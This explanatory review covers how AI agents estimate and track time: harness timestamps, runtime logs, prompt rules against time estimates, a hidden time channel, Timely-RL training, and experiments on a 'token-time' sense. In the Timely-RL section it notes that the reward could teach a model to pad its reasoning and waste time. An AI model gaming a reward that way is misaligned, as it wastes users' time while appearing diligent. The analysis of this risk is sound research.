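| Times in the text | Estimates of finished work, use of old information, requested working times | Forecasts |
| A log of past durations | Forecasts | Use of old information |
| A ban on time estimates | Plans with absurd schedules | The agent's ignorance of how long its work takes |
| Elapsed time outside the text | Use of old information | Forecasts |
| Training with a clock | Whatever the training rewards, such as finishing on time | Errors the training doesn't cover |

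### Times in messages and tool results

The simplest remedy is for the harness to write the time into the conversation. Codex offers this only as an experimental option, but OpenClaw, an agent harness that takes messages from apps such as WhatsApp, does it by default. According to OpenClaw's *Date and time*, the harness puts the date and time before every incoming message, precise to the second. It also adds the time since the previous message, such as "+30s" or "+2m", so the model doesn't have to subtract one timestamp from another.

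A stamp on incoming messages doesn't help an agent that works alone for two hours, because no message arrives in that time. The harness would have to stamp tool results as well. Claude Code lets users attach their own shell commands to events such as tool calls, so a user could add a line like this after every command:

this turn: 14 min; last command: 3 s; since the user's previous message: 2 h

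Knowing how long a turn has lasted would help an agent work for a requested time. It would also learn from each command's duration how long tools take on the project, and it could tell from the time between messages that earlier lookups may be out of date.

Nobody appears to have tested the three figures together, and the evidence on each is mixed. A tool that returned the elapsed time made agents' estimates of how long finished work had taken almost exact, and a countdown helped the negotiators that Sehgal and colleagues studied. But when Cheng and colleagues added the elapsed time to timestamps, most models got no better at using old information, and some of the agents that Su and colleagues tested looked up the date and then ignored it. Supplying the time seems to work best when the question is about time.

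Some users recommend telling the agent to check the clock before it decides that a program has hung, and listing the usual duration of slow commands in the project's instruction file. This advice is untested, but it makes sense because a model can't learn from its training how long a particular project takes to build.

### A log that corrects forecasts

A clock doesn't help with forecasts, but a log of earlier tasks can. Suppose an agent's log for a project contains these entries.

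| Past task | Forecast | Runtime | Forecast ÷ runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a search page | 60 min | 5 min | 12 |
| Rewrite the login | 240 min | 15 min | 16 |
| Repair the export | 90 min | 5 min | 18 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is the cube root of 12 × 16 × 18, or about 15. If the agent forecasts 180 minutes for its next task, dividing by 15 gives 12 minutes. If the task then takes 10 minutes, correcting the forecast with the log has reduced the error from a factor of 18 to 1.2.

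The correction fails when the new task is unlike the old ones. If the next job ends with a test suite that runs for two hours, correcting from the log still cuts a 180-minute forecast to 12 minutes, though the original forecast was much closer. Recording tool time separately would help, because an agent that knows it will run the suite could add those two hours without scaling them down.

If the errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's AgentTime forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing every forecast by three would lower the deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6. The assumption fits well, since it implies that 82% of the forecasts were too high and the actual figure was 83%. A single correction factor would help Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra less, because their forecasts have little bias.

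The harness could instead put recent log entries in the prompt and let the model adjust its forecast. The model might pick out the most similar past tasks, which a fixed correction factor can't do. There seems to be no published test of this on agents' own runtimes, and the closest evidence is discouraging. When Anthropic gave Claude ten solved examples of how long programming tickets took people, its estimates hardly improved.

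### Why a fixed exchange rate goes out of date

Some users put a fixed correction in the prompt, telling the agent how much human work it can do in a minute. If a job takes a person two hours, and an agent spends 8 minutes generating text and 4 minutes running tests, the agent does ten minutes of human work per minute. The table shows how that rate changes when one factor changes.

| Change | Generating | Tests | Total | Speed relative to the person |
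|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 min | 4 min | 12 min | 10 times |
| The provider generates tokens 2.5 times as fast | 3.2 min | 4 min | 7.2 min | 17 times |
| A new model writes twice as much before finishing | 16 min | 4 min | 20 min | 6 times |
| The test suite triples in length | 8 min | 12 min | 20 min | 6 times |

A new model can therefore make the old rate too low or too high, depending on whether it writes faster or writes more. The time taken also depends on the harness. In the harness swap by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5.1 typically took 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. On the exam questions, it generated about 80 tokens per second in both but wrote 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex.

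The speed can change without the user knowing. In November 2026 Anthropic added fast mode for customers who run Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud service, and Claude Code falls back to standard speed if Vertex rejects the request. A prompt written for fast mode would then be wrong. A log of runtimes also goes out of date, but it keeps collecting new entries, and if each entry includes the model, harness and speed setting, runtimes from before and after an upgrade can be kept separate.

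An agent told in its prompt that it works ten times as fast as a person might also divide the wrong estimate by ten. Models already forecast less time for themselves than for a person. If an agent would estimate two hours for a person and 30 minutes for itself, it should divide the two hours and answer 12 minutes. If it divides its own estimate instead, it will answer 3 minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave it to future work to test whether agents estimate better when they know their own generation speed.

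### Instructions about time estimates

Anthropic has tried removing the estimates altogether. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy of the harness's standing instructions that a user captured on 9 December 2025, has a section headed "Planning without timelines". It tells the model to give concrete steps without time estimates, to leave scheduling to users, and never to suggest timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks" or "we can do this later". The prompt's only information about time is the current date.

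A broader version from early 2026, in *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, tells the model to avoid predicting how long tasks will take, "whether for your own work or for users planning projects".

The rule prevents wrong estimates but doesn't provide accurate ones. That is enough for a user who only wants the work done, but a user deciding whether to wait at the desk or go to lunch still doesn't know how long the agent will take. The broader version also blocks some useful answers, because models estimate how long work takes people better than how long their own work takes, and a manager planning a project for people may want that estimate.

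A ban on writing estimates also would not necessarily change how an agent behaves. The agent may still treat a large refactoring as too much for one session without naming a number of weeks. The early 2026 prompt addresses this with a separate instruction to defer to the user's judgement about whether a task is too large to attempt.

Neither prompt comes with a measurement of its effect. The complaint that Claude Code scheduled six to eight hours for ten minutes of work dates from 2026, after the rule first appeared, so either the model sometimes ignored the rule or that version didn't contain it. An experimenter could measure the rule's effect by sending the same planning requests with and without it and counting how many replies include a schedule.

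It is also unclear whether the rule still exists. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Its examples of deleted rules concern code comments and planning documents, not time estimates.

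Another untested suggestion is to ask for estimates in files changed or tool calls instead of days. People don't have a long history of scheduling work in these units, so the model has less to copy. The user would learn how big the change is, which may be more useful for reviewing it, but not when it will be finished. The estimates could still be wrong, since agents that forecast their token use guessed too low.

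### Elapsed time outside the text

A harness can leave times out of the text, a long conversation can bury them, and a user or a web page can contradict them. *ChronoState*, from August 2026, tests feeding the elapsed time directly into the model's computation, without putting it in the prompt.

A trusted clock outside the model supplies the elapsed time in seconds, and a fixed formula turns it into 31 numbers. Thirty are sines and cosines of the time divided by constants that range from two seconds to a week. Like the hands of a clock, the fast ones distinguish seconds and the slow ones distinguish days. The remaining number is a logarithm, which keeps rising while the sines and cosines repeat.

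As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, h, which every layer updates. At 35 points in the network, the system changes this list to

h′ = h + α × (γ × h + β)

The lists γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and the gate α controls how strongly the time affects each number in h. The gate starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the added parts, and training then opens it. Training leaves the underlying model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, unchanged and adjusts only the added parts and some small adapters, which together make up 0.31% of the parameters.

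The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions with four possible actions, so random guessing scores 25%. In one type, a saved result is valid for a limited time, such as half an hour. The right action is to reuse the result after five minutes but refresh it after two hours. Other questions involve background jobs, deadlines, idle sessions, usage quotas, or several of these at once.

| Setup | Accuracy |
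|---|---|
| Trained with hidden time, given the true time | 93% |
| Same model, hidden time set to zero | 55% |
| Same model, given the time from another question | 33% |
| Trained with the time written in the prompt | 99% |
| Untrained model, time written in the prompt | 37% |
| Untrained model, no time | 37% |

The model uses the hidden time. When the researchers gave it the time from another question, it chose the action that suited that time in about 90% of the cases where that action was possible and differed from the correct answer.

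The model trained on written times did best, though, so the hidden route isn't better than text. The improvement depended on training, since the untrained model gained nothing from a time in the prompt. Similarly, the small models in Cheng and colleagues' study made little use of timestamps until they were trained.

Accuracy fell to 84% for durations that were not in the training data and to 51% for questions about quotas alone, which the model had seen only in combination with other conditions. The model therefore hadn't fully learned the underlying rule. A few lines of code would answer every question correctly, and the paper recommends code for simple expiry checks.

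When the prompt gave a false time and the hidden channel gave the true one, the model followed the hidden channel in 91% of cases. This is useful if the text is untrustworthy, but a faulty clock would mislead the model without leaving any trace in the conversation.

### Why a token budget isn't a time budget

The model in *ChronoState* only has to choose an action. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to manage its time over a whole task. Earlier methods mostly limited how much text a model could generate, which doesn't limit the time it spends waiting for tools.

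Tool delays also affect which model does best. Suppose a small model takes 5 seconds to generate each step, a large one takes 15, and both have 300 seconds. The table shows how many steps each can complete.

| Tool delay per step | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 |
| 2 s | 42 | 17 |
| 10 s | 20 | 12 |
| 50 s | 5 | 4 |

Ma and colleagues trained six Qwen3 models of different sizes to play text adventure games, and found that the best size depended on how quickly the tools responded. Without delays, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion ones at *Detective* with 50 to 120 seconds to play. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games tested. The small model gets three times as many attempts as the large one when tools are fast, but it loses that advantage when they are slow, and the quality of each step then matters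 more.

An agent should therefore act quickly when its tools are fast and reason more before each step when they are slow. To do that, it needs a way to tell how much time has passed.

### Training a model to use a time budget

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Timely-Eval, measures how well models perform within a time limit. It includes text games, four machine-learning tasks, and questions from three maths and science problem sets (AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond). The researchers first timed each model on every question without a limit. They then allowed it 0.75, 1, 2 or 3 times as long and counted late answers as wrong.

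The models could call a timer and were told to treat time as their most critical resource, but this often wasn't enough to keep them on time. When given 75% of its usual time, the small model Qwen3-8B finished only 30% to 48% of questions on time, depending on the question set. GPT-5.1 called the timer on just 8% of the GPQA and MATH questions.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on examples that included about a million solutions by a larger model working with a timer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. In their version, called Timely-RL, an answer to a question earns:

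- 0 if it is late
- 0.1 if it is on time but wrong
- 0.6 + 0.4 × sin(90° × time used ÷ time limit) if it is on time and correct

A correct answer scores about 0.6 if it is almost immediate, 0.88 halfway through the allotted time, 0.995 at 90% of the limit, and 1 at the limit. Waiting past the 90% mark therefore adds at most 0.005, while the model risks losing the entire score if it answers late.

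During training, the researchers also sped up or slowed down the timer and added noise to imitate different machines. The model couldn't rely on a single generation speed, so it had to check the timer. After training, it checked the timer on every question in the tightest test, which allowed 0.75 times the usual time. The table gives the share of questions each version finished on time in that test.

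| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned, then Timely-RL | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so Timely-RL probably beat fine-tuning there by only two questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a time constraint undid most or all of the gain on AIME and MATH. A developer who teaches a model to keep time may therefore have to keep rewarding timekeeping in later training.

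Finishing on time also led to more correct answers. Accuracy within the same limit rose from 27% to 33% on AIME, from 20% to 36% on GPQA Diamond and from 42% to 52% on MATH. The trained model was still late on almost half of the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, finished 75% of the MATH questions on time.

The gains on the other tasks look far larger, but the model may simply have learned those tasks. The average score in the game *Zork* rose from 2.3 to 27.5, and accuracy at identifying plants from their leaves rose from 32% to 94%. But all four test games were among the 16 used for training, and the reinforcement learning seems to have used the same four machine-learning tasks as the test.

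Timely-RL could also teach a model to waste time, because a correct answer earns more if it comes later. The trained model didn't always exploit this. In one example, it answered a geometry question after 1.36 of the 5.31 seconds allowed, for a reward of about 0.76, although waiting until the fifth second would have earned nearly 1. Its reasoning got longer when it had more time, but the paper doesn't separate useful reasoning from padding.

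### Whether developers already train for this

GPT-6 Astra follows requested working times much more closely than GPT-5.6 Sol, although both come from OpenAI and ran in the same harness. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko hypothesize that reinforcement learning that emphasizes duration instructions could produce this kind of control, but no developer appears to have confirmed training a model this way.

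*Timely Machine* makes the idea plausible, since a clock and the right examples improved a small model's timekeeping. But its questions and games had time limits of seconds to minutes, while Astra also kept to time when asked to work for hours. A reward for using the full time would also explain why Astra sometimes slept until its time was up, though Astra may just have been following the instruction to work for a full period.

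Astra may instead be better at following instructions of every kind. A test could ask both models to make exactly 40 tool calls or write exactly 2,000 words. If Astra's lead were as large on those tasks as it is on time, better instruction-following could explain both leads without any training on durations.

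## Whether a model has any sense of duration of its own

An agent could judge a duration in three ways. It could read a clock, as GPT-6 Astra presumably did when it stopped close to the requested time. It could infer the duration from other evidence, such as the length of a transcript or the number of packages it installed. Or it could use a duration signal, something inside it that changes as time passes even if everything it reads and writes stays the same.

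People can do all three. Someone at a bus stop can check the time on their phone, or notice that their coffee has gone cold. Without either, they would still have some idea whether they had waited one minute or twenty.

An agent can estimate elapsed time accurately from a clock or a long transcript, even if it has no duration signal of its own. It might also have a signal but convert it badly into minutes, so the accuracy of its estimates doesn't show whether it has one. A fair test has to vary the duration while keeping the clocks and the other evidence the same.

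### How people and animals time intervals

People have no sensory organ for time, yet they can sometimes distinguish durations that differ by only 10 milliseconds, according to *Modality differences in timing and the filled-duration illusion* (Williams, Yüksel and colleagues, 2018). Theories of timing therefore rely on processes that nobody can observe directly.

Much of the evidence comes from animals. *What is all the noise about in interval timing?* describes a standard experiment in which an animal gets a reward for the first lever press after a fixed interval, such as 30 seconds since the last reward. Trained animals typically start pressing once a certain proportion of the interval has passed, although no external signal marks the time.

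The most popular explanation is scalar expectancy theory, which *Rationalizing Decision-Making* summarises. A pacemaker produces a steady stream of pulses. When the interval starts, the pulses begin to flow into an accumulator, which counts them:

count = pulses per second × seconds

The animal compares the count with one it remembers from earlier intervals. At five pulses per second, for example, a 30-second interval gives a count of 150. If the pacemaker later speeds up to six pulses per second, the count reaches 150 after 25 seconds, and the animal expects the reward too early.

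In a rival account, the behavioural theory of timing, the start of an interval sets off a fixed sequence of states in the animal. The animal judges how much time has passed by how far it has moved through the sequence.

*Psychophysical dissection of temporal error monitoring* describes the usual finding that the standard deviation of a person's time estimates rises in proportion to the duration. If someone's estimates of 10 seconds have a standard deviation of about 1 second, their estimates of a minute will have a standard deviation of about 6 seconds.

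The pacemaker is a theoretical model that fits the behaviour, but *What does scalar timing tell us about neural dynamics?* points out that researchers know much less about how neurons produce it. Both theories need something in the animal to keep changing while it waits, and a language model may have nothing that changes in this way.

### The argument from serving speed

A standard text model's next token depends only on the tokens so far and a random choice, not on the generation speed.

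Suppose a provider runs the same model on two machines, one producing 50 tokens per second and the other 100. Both happen to write the same 1,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. The user then asks how long that took. The correct answers are 20 seconds and 10 seconds, but the model has the same input in both cases, so it gives each possible answer with the same probability:

P(answer | tokens, slow machine) = P(answer | tokens, fast machine)

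If the user asked a thousand times on each machine, the two sets of answers would differ only by chance.

Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that a computer can stop for any length of time between two tokens and then continue with no effect on the output. The same is true between two messages and, in principle, halfway through the computation of a single token. A brain can't pause like this without missing what happens around it in the meantime, such as a pan boiling over while its owner is cooking.

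The argument also sets a limit on accuracy. Suppose a reply takes t seconds on the fast machine and k × t on the slow one, and the agent estimates A seconds, somewhere between the two. If both speeds are equally common, the deviation is

√((A ÷ t) × (k × t ÷ A)) = √k

A cancels out, so no estimate can bring the deviation below √k. That minimum is about 1.6 for Anthropic's fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode, and about 2.2 for the fivefold range of speeds in Garikaparthi's example.

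The argument assumes that the two transcripts are identical. If a test times out on the slow machine, or a tool prints how long it ran, the model has evidence of the difference. The argument also ignores tiny rounding differences between machines, which can occasionally change an output but aren't a usable measure of time.

With those qualifications, the argument shows that a standard text model has no duration signal, but its estimates could still be accurate. A model could learn from training that it usually writes 50 tokens per second and correctly estimate that 1,000 tokens will take 20 seconds. If the provider then doubled the speed, the same estimate would be twice the actual time. Human timing has the same weakness if it relies on a pacemaker, since a change in the pacemaker's rate also causes errors.

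A model could also receive the time through an input other than text, such as the hidden channel in *ChronoState*. But the paper states that the model doesn't measure time itself, so it is still reading a clock.

A voice model might come closer to having a duration signal. If it receives a fixed amount of sound every second, a count of that input would keep rising even while nobody spoke. GPT-Live processes sound continuously, but that alone doesn't show that it keeps such a count.

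Wang and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks and state-space models, which read text one token at a time and update a running summary of it, could perceive time differently. But if the summary doesn't change between tokens, a pause has no effect on it. A network could register the length of a pause only if its internal state changed during the pause, for example by fading at a steady rate.

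### Judging which reply took longer

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models have some awareness of time passing. They ran three experiments to test the token-time hypothesis, their proposal that models use tokens as a unit of time.

In the first experiment, models read 300 pairs of conversations between a user and a chatbot. Both conversations in a pair began with the same request, but one reply was much longer. The model had to choose which reply had taken longer to generate.

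The researchers tested six open-weight models, two of which (R1-Llama and QwQ) were trained in extended reasoning. In some settings they told the models that generation time is proportional to the number of tokens, or printed each conversation's token count. In others they added made-up timestamps. When the timestamps contradicted the lengths, the correct answer was the one based on the timestamps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

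| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Llama 70B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 66.8 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 91.3 | 87.9 | 91.5 |
| Text and hint | 71.2 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| Text, hint and token counts | 92.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Timestamps that agree with the lengths | 80.9 | 76.8 | 96.6 | 93.5 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
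| Timestamps that contradict the lengths | 26.8 | 47.7 | 82.5 | 74.0 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| Contradictory timestamps and token counts | 12.9 | 16.3 | 48.8 | 40.1 | 94.3 | 99.1 |

In the three settings without timestamps, the prompt included an instruction to assume that the same system had written both replies at the same constant speed. Under that assumption, the longer reply must have taken longer to write, so the model could answer by comparing the lengths of the texts, without any sense of how long either took.

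The models' explanations support this reading. With the text alone, they cited its length in 53% to 74% of cases and mostly cited its content in the rest, such as the topic's difficulty. With the hint, they cited length at least 94% of the time, but accuracy rose by less than five percentage points. Accuracy became nearly perfect only when the prompt included the token counts. The models therefore seem to have struggled mainly to tell which text was longer, which has little to do with time.

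The settings with timestamps test whether a model can subtract one time from another. The two reasoning models did this well even when the longer reply had taken less time. In those cases, the other models often still chose the longer reply as the slower one. This is good evidence for a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models use length as a substitute for time and some often do so even when they have timestamps.

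However, none of the settings asked a model about its own runtime, as Garikaparthi did with pairs of completed tasks.

### Hurrying when told to hurry

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the same six models 2,017 questions on general knowledge, maths and science, once normally and once with an added plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now."

The plea shortened the answers by an average of 10.6% on the easiest set, 8.4% on the maths problems and 5.5% on the hardest science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the first two sets and rose a little on the third. Wang and colleagues call this temporal empathy, because the models seem to recognise that the user is short of time.

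The models saved very little time for users in a big hurry. Llama 3.3 70B shortened its answers to the easiest questions from 289 tokens to 259, which saves 0.6 seconds at 50 tokens per second. QwQ 32B still wrote about 6,300 tokens per answer on the hardest set, which would take just over two minutes at that speed. A model with a sense of how long its answers took would probably have cut more.

The models may also have shortened their answers without considering time. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "quick" and "brief" often go together in text, so a request for speed could lead to a short answer by association. A test could add to the prompt that the whole answer will appear instantly, whatever its length. A model that shortens its answers to save time would then have no reason to do so, while one that associates hurry with brevity would probably still write less.

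### Finding the bomb

The third experiment, BombRush, is a game on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The agent has to reach a hidden bomb before it explodes, using a signal that gives the bomb's distance and direction. The agent has 300 simulated seconds, and every token it writes uses some of them. For Llama 3.3 70B, each token used 0.042 seconds, so a step with 287 tokens of reasoning took about 12 seconds. In a control version, the agent looked for treasure with no time limit.

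Two of the four models tested, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ 32B, wrote less per step as the time ran out. In the treasure hunt their output per step stayed about the same, so getting closer to the target doesn't alone explain the drop. Qwen2.5 72B, which already wrote only about 60 tokens per step, hardly changed. R1-Llama 70B cut its output sharply after the first step in every version, including the one without a time limit.

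But at each step, the game showed the agents how many seconds remained and how many their last round of reasoning had used. The instructions also explained that longer reasoning uses up more time and told the agents to simplify their decisions as the situation became more critical. An agent that writes less under these conditions is following instructions with the help of a countdown.

The time limit in the basic game was also generous. No model ran out of time in more than 6% of its runs, and successful runs ended with an average of more than half the time left. In a harder version, where the bomb moved and the agent had to spend turns locating it, models ran out of time in 10% to 30% of runs.

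A small change would make BombRush a better test of the token-time hypothesis. The researchers could tell the agent once, at the start, how much time each token uses, and then hide the remaining time. An agent that still wrote less towards the end would have to be keeping some count of its own output.

### Counts inside the model

There is good evidence that models keep counts of some kind. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width, such as an old email that breaks every line at 50 characters. To predict where a line will end, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains and determine whether the next word will fit.

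Gurnee and colleagues found that the model keeps an internal count of the characters since the last line break. Different parts of the count respond to different ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. They compare this with the way animals perceive numbers, and it also resembles the way human timing errors grow with duration. When they replaced the count with one for a different position in the line, the model changed its prediction about the line break. The model therefore uses the count, but the count measures characters and restarts on every line.

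Other studies look for the length of a whole reply in a model's internal numbers. They use probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from those numbers. In *LARFT* (2026), a probe could estimate the reply's current length from the second layer onwards, and its final length from deeper layers, around the tenth. The first result is less surprising, because a standard model receives information about each token's position.

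Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's reply, even before the model had written anything. On one set of school maths problems, the probe's prediction for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the typical length. A formula using only the question's words and length achieved about half of that improvement, so the probe may partly be detecting what kind of question the model has received.

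The predicted remaining length also changed during the reply. It rose by 73 tokens on average when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often precedes a self-correction, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without the word. The increase might reflect an internal estimate that more work lies ahead, or the probe might be reacting to the word itself.

Merzouk and colleagues also pushed Llama's internal state along the direction their probe had found. The average reply shrank from 227 tokens to 155 when they pushed one way and grew to 283 when they pushed the other. This shows that the direction can influence length, but they didn't compare it with random directions, and they leave open whether the model normally uses the estimate.

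*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a simple calculation from the current token position and the usual total length often estimated progress through a chain of reasoning about as well as a probe did. Much of what looks like a sense of remaining work may therefore just be a count of the tokens so far.

Even if a model contains a good estimate of its reply's length, it may not be able to report it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models how many tokens their answers would have, and the models' estimates were far less accurate than the predictions of probes. For models without instruction training, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, even after worked examples. The researchers measured the real lengths in separate runs, without asking for an estimate, which could have lowered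 the correlation somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

Similarly, an agent might have useful internal information about how much it is going to write but base its stated forecast on something else, such as how long similar work takes people.

### Whether a token count is a sense of duration

A running count of tokens resembles the accumulator in scalar expectancy theory, with tokens in place of pulses. It resembles the behavioural theory of timing even more, because a model could judge how long it has been working from how far it has got in its text. The main difference is that a token count stops tracking elapsed time when the speed changes or the model has to wait.

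| Situation | Count of pacemaker pulses | Count of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing at a steady speed | Rises steadily | Rises steadily |
| Writing the same text at half the speed | Ends twice as high | Ends at the same number |
| Waiting 30 minutes for a tool that returns one line | Rises throughout | Rises by a few tokens |
| A two-week gap between messages | Rises throughout | Doesn't change |

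(The pacemaker column is idealised, since pulse-counting theories mostly concern much shorter intervals than two weeks.)

A model can estimate duration well from its token count only when it writes without interruption at a familiar speed. An agent that relied on the count would misjudge how long its pauses lasted, as the agents in AI Village did.

Nobody seems to have shown that models use these internal counts to estimate time. An experimenter could give a model a transcript without time cues, alter its internal count of the length so far, and ask how long the work took. If a higher count led to a longer estimate, the model would have something that works like a sense of duration. Its accuracy would depend on the speed staying the same.

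### Philosophers on the present moment

Philosophers have also asked what it takes to perceive time, and Shanahan applies some of their ideas to chatbots. William James argued that people experience the present as having some duration, and compared it to a saddle on which we sit and look both backwards and forwards in time. Edmund Husserl similarly divided experience into an impression of what is present, a retention of what has just passed and an expectation of what is about to come. When we listen to a tune, for example, we hear each note as following the last one and leading to the next.

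James contrasted human consciousness with one like the spark of a glow-worm, which lights up only the point it covers. Shanahan argues that nothing about a chatbot's architecture confines it to the present instant in this way, even though it computes one token at a time and can stop between any two. In his view, each computation draws on the whole conversation so far and serves to predict what comes next.

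This doesn't give a chatbot a sense of duration, though, because a model can retain the past without measuring how long ago it was. It can have something like James's backward and forward views and still be unable to tell a gap of two seconds from one of two weeks. If the probes of Merzouk and colleagues are detecting a forward view, it is measured in tokens.

Shanahan also considers what "I" could refer to when a chatbot uses the word. Candidates include the model itself, which serves many users at once, and the single conversation, a self that "flickers into being" with each message and lies dormant in between. On the second view, "temporal blindness" is a slightly misleading name, because it suggests that the agent was present during the gap but failed to notice it. No computation took place in which it could have noticed anything, whereas a sleeping person's brain stays active all night.

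Shanahan's ideas concern chatbots of early 2024 without tools, extended reasoning or memory across conversations. An agent that receives timestamps with its tool results has more information about time. He also presents his descriptions as poetic, not as a theory of what happens inside a chatbot, and suggests that the question of how a chatbot experiences time might have no answer.

Whether a model experiences anything is a separate question from whether it can measure time. A kitchen timer measures time, though few people think it has experiences, and a conscious person absorbed in work can lose track of time. A model's reports of how long something felt don't settle whether it has a sense of duration because, as Bao and Srikumar point out, a model with no internal timing mechanism can predict what would feel longer to a person.
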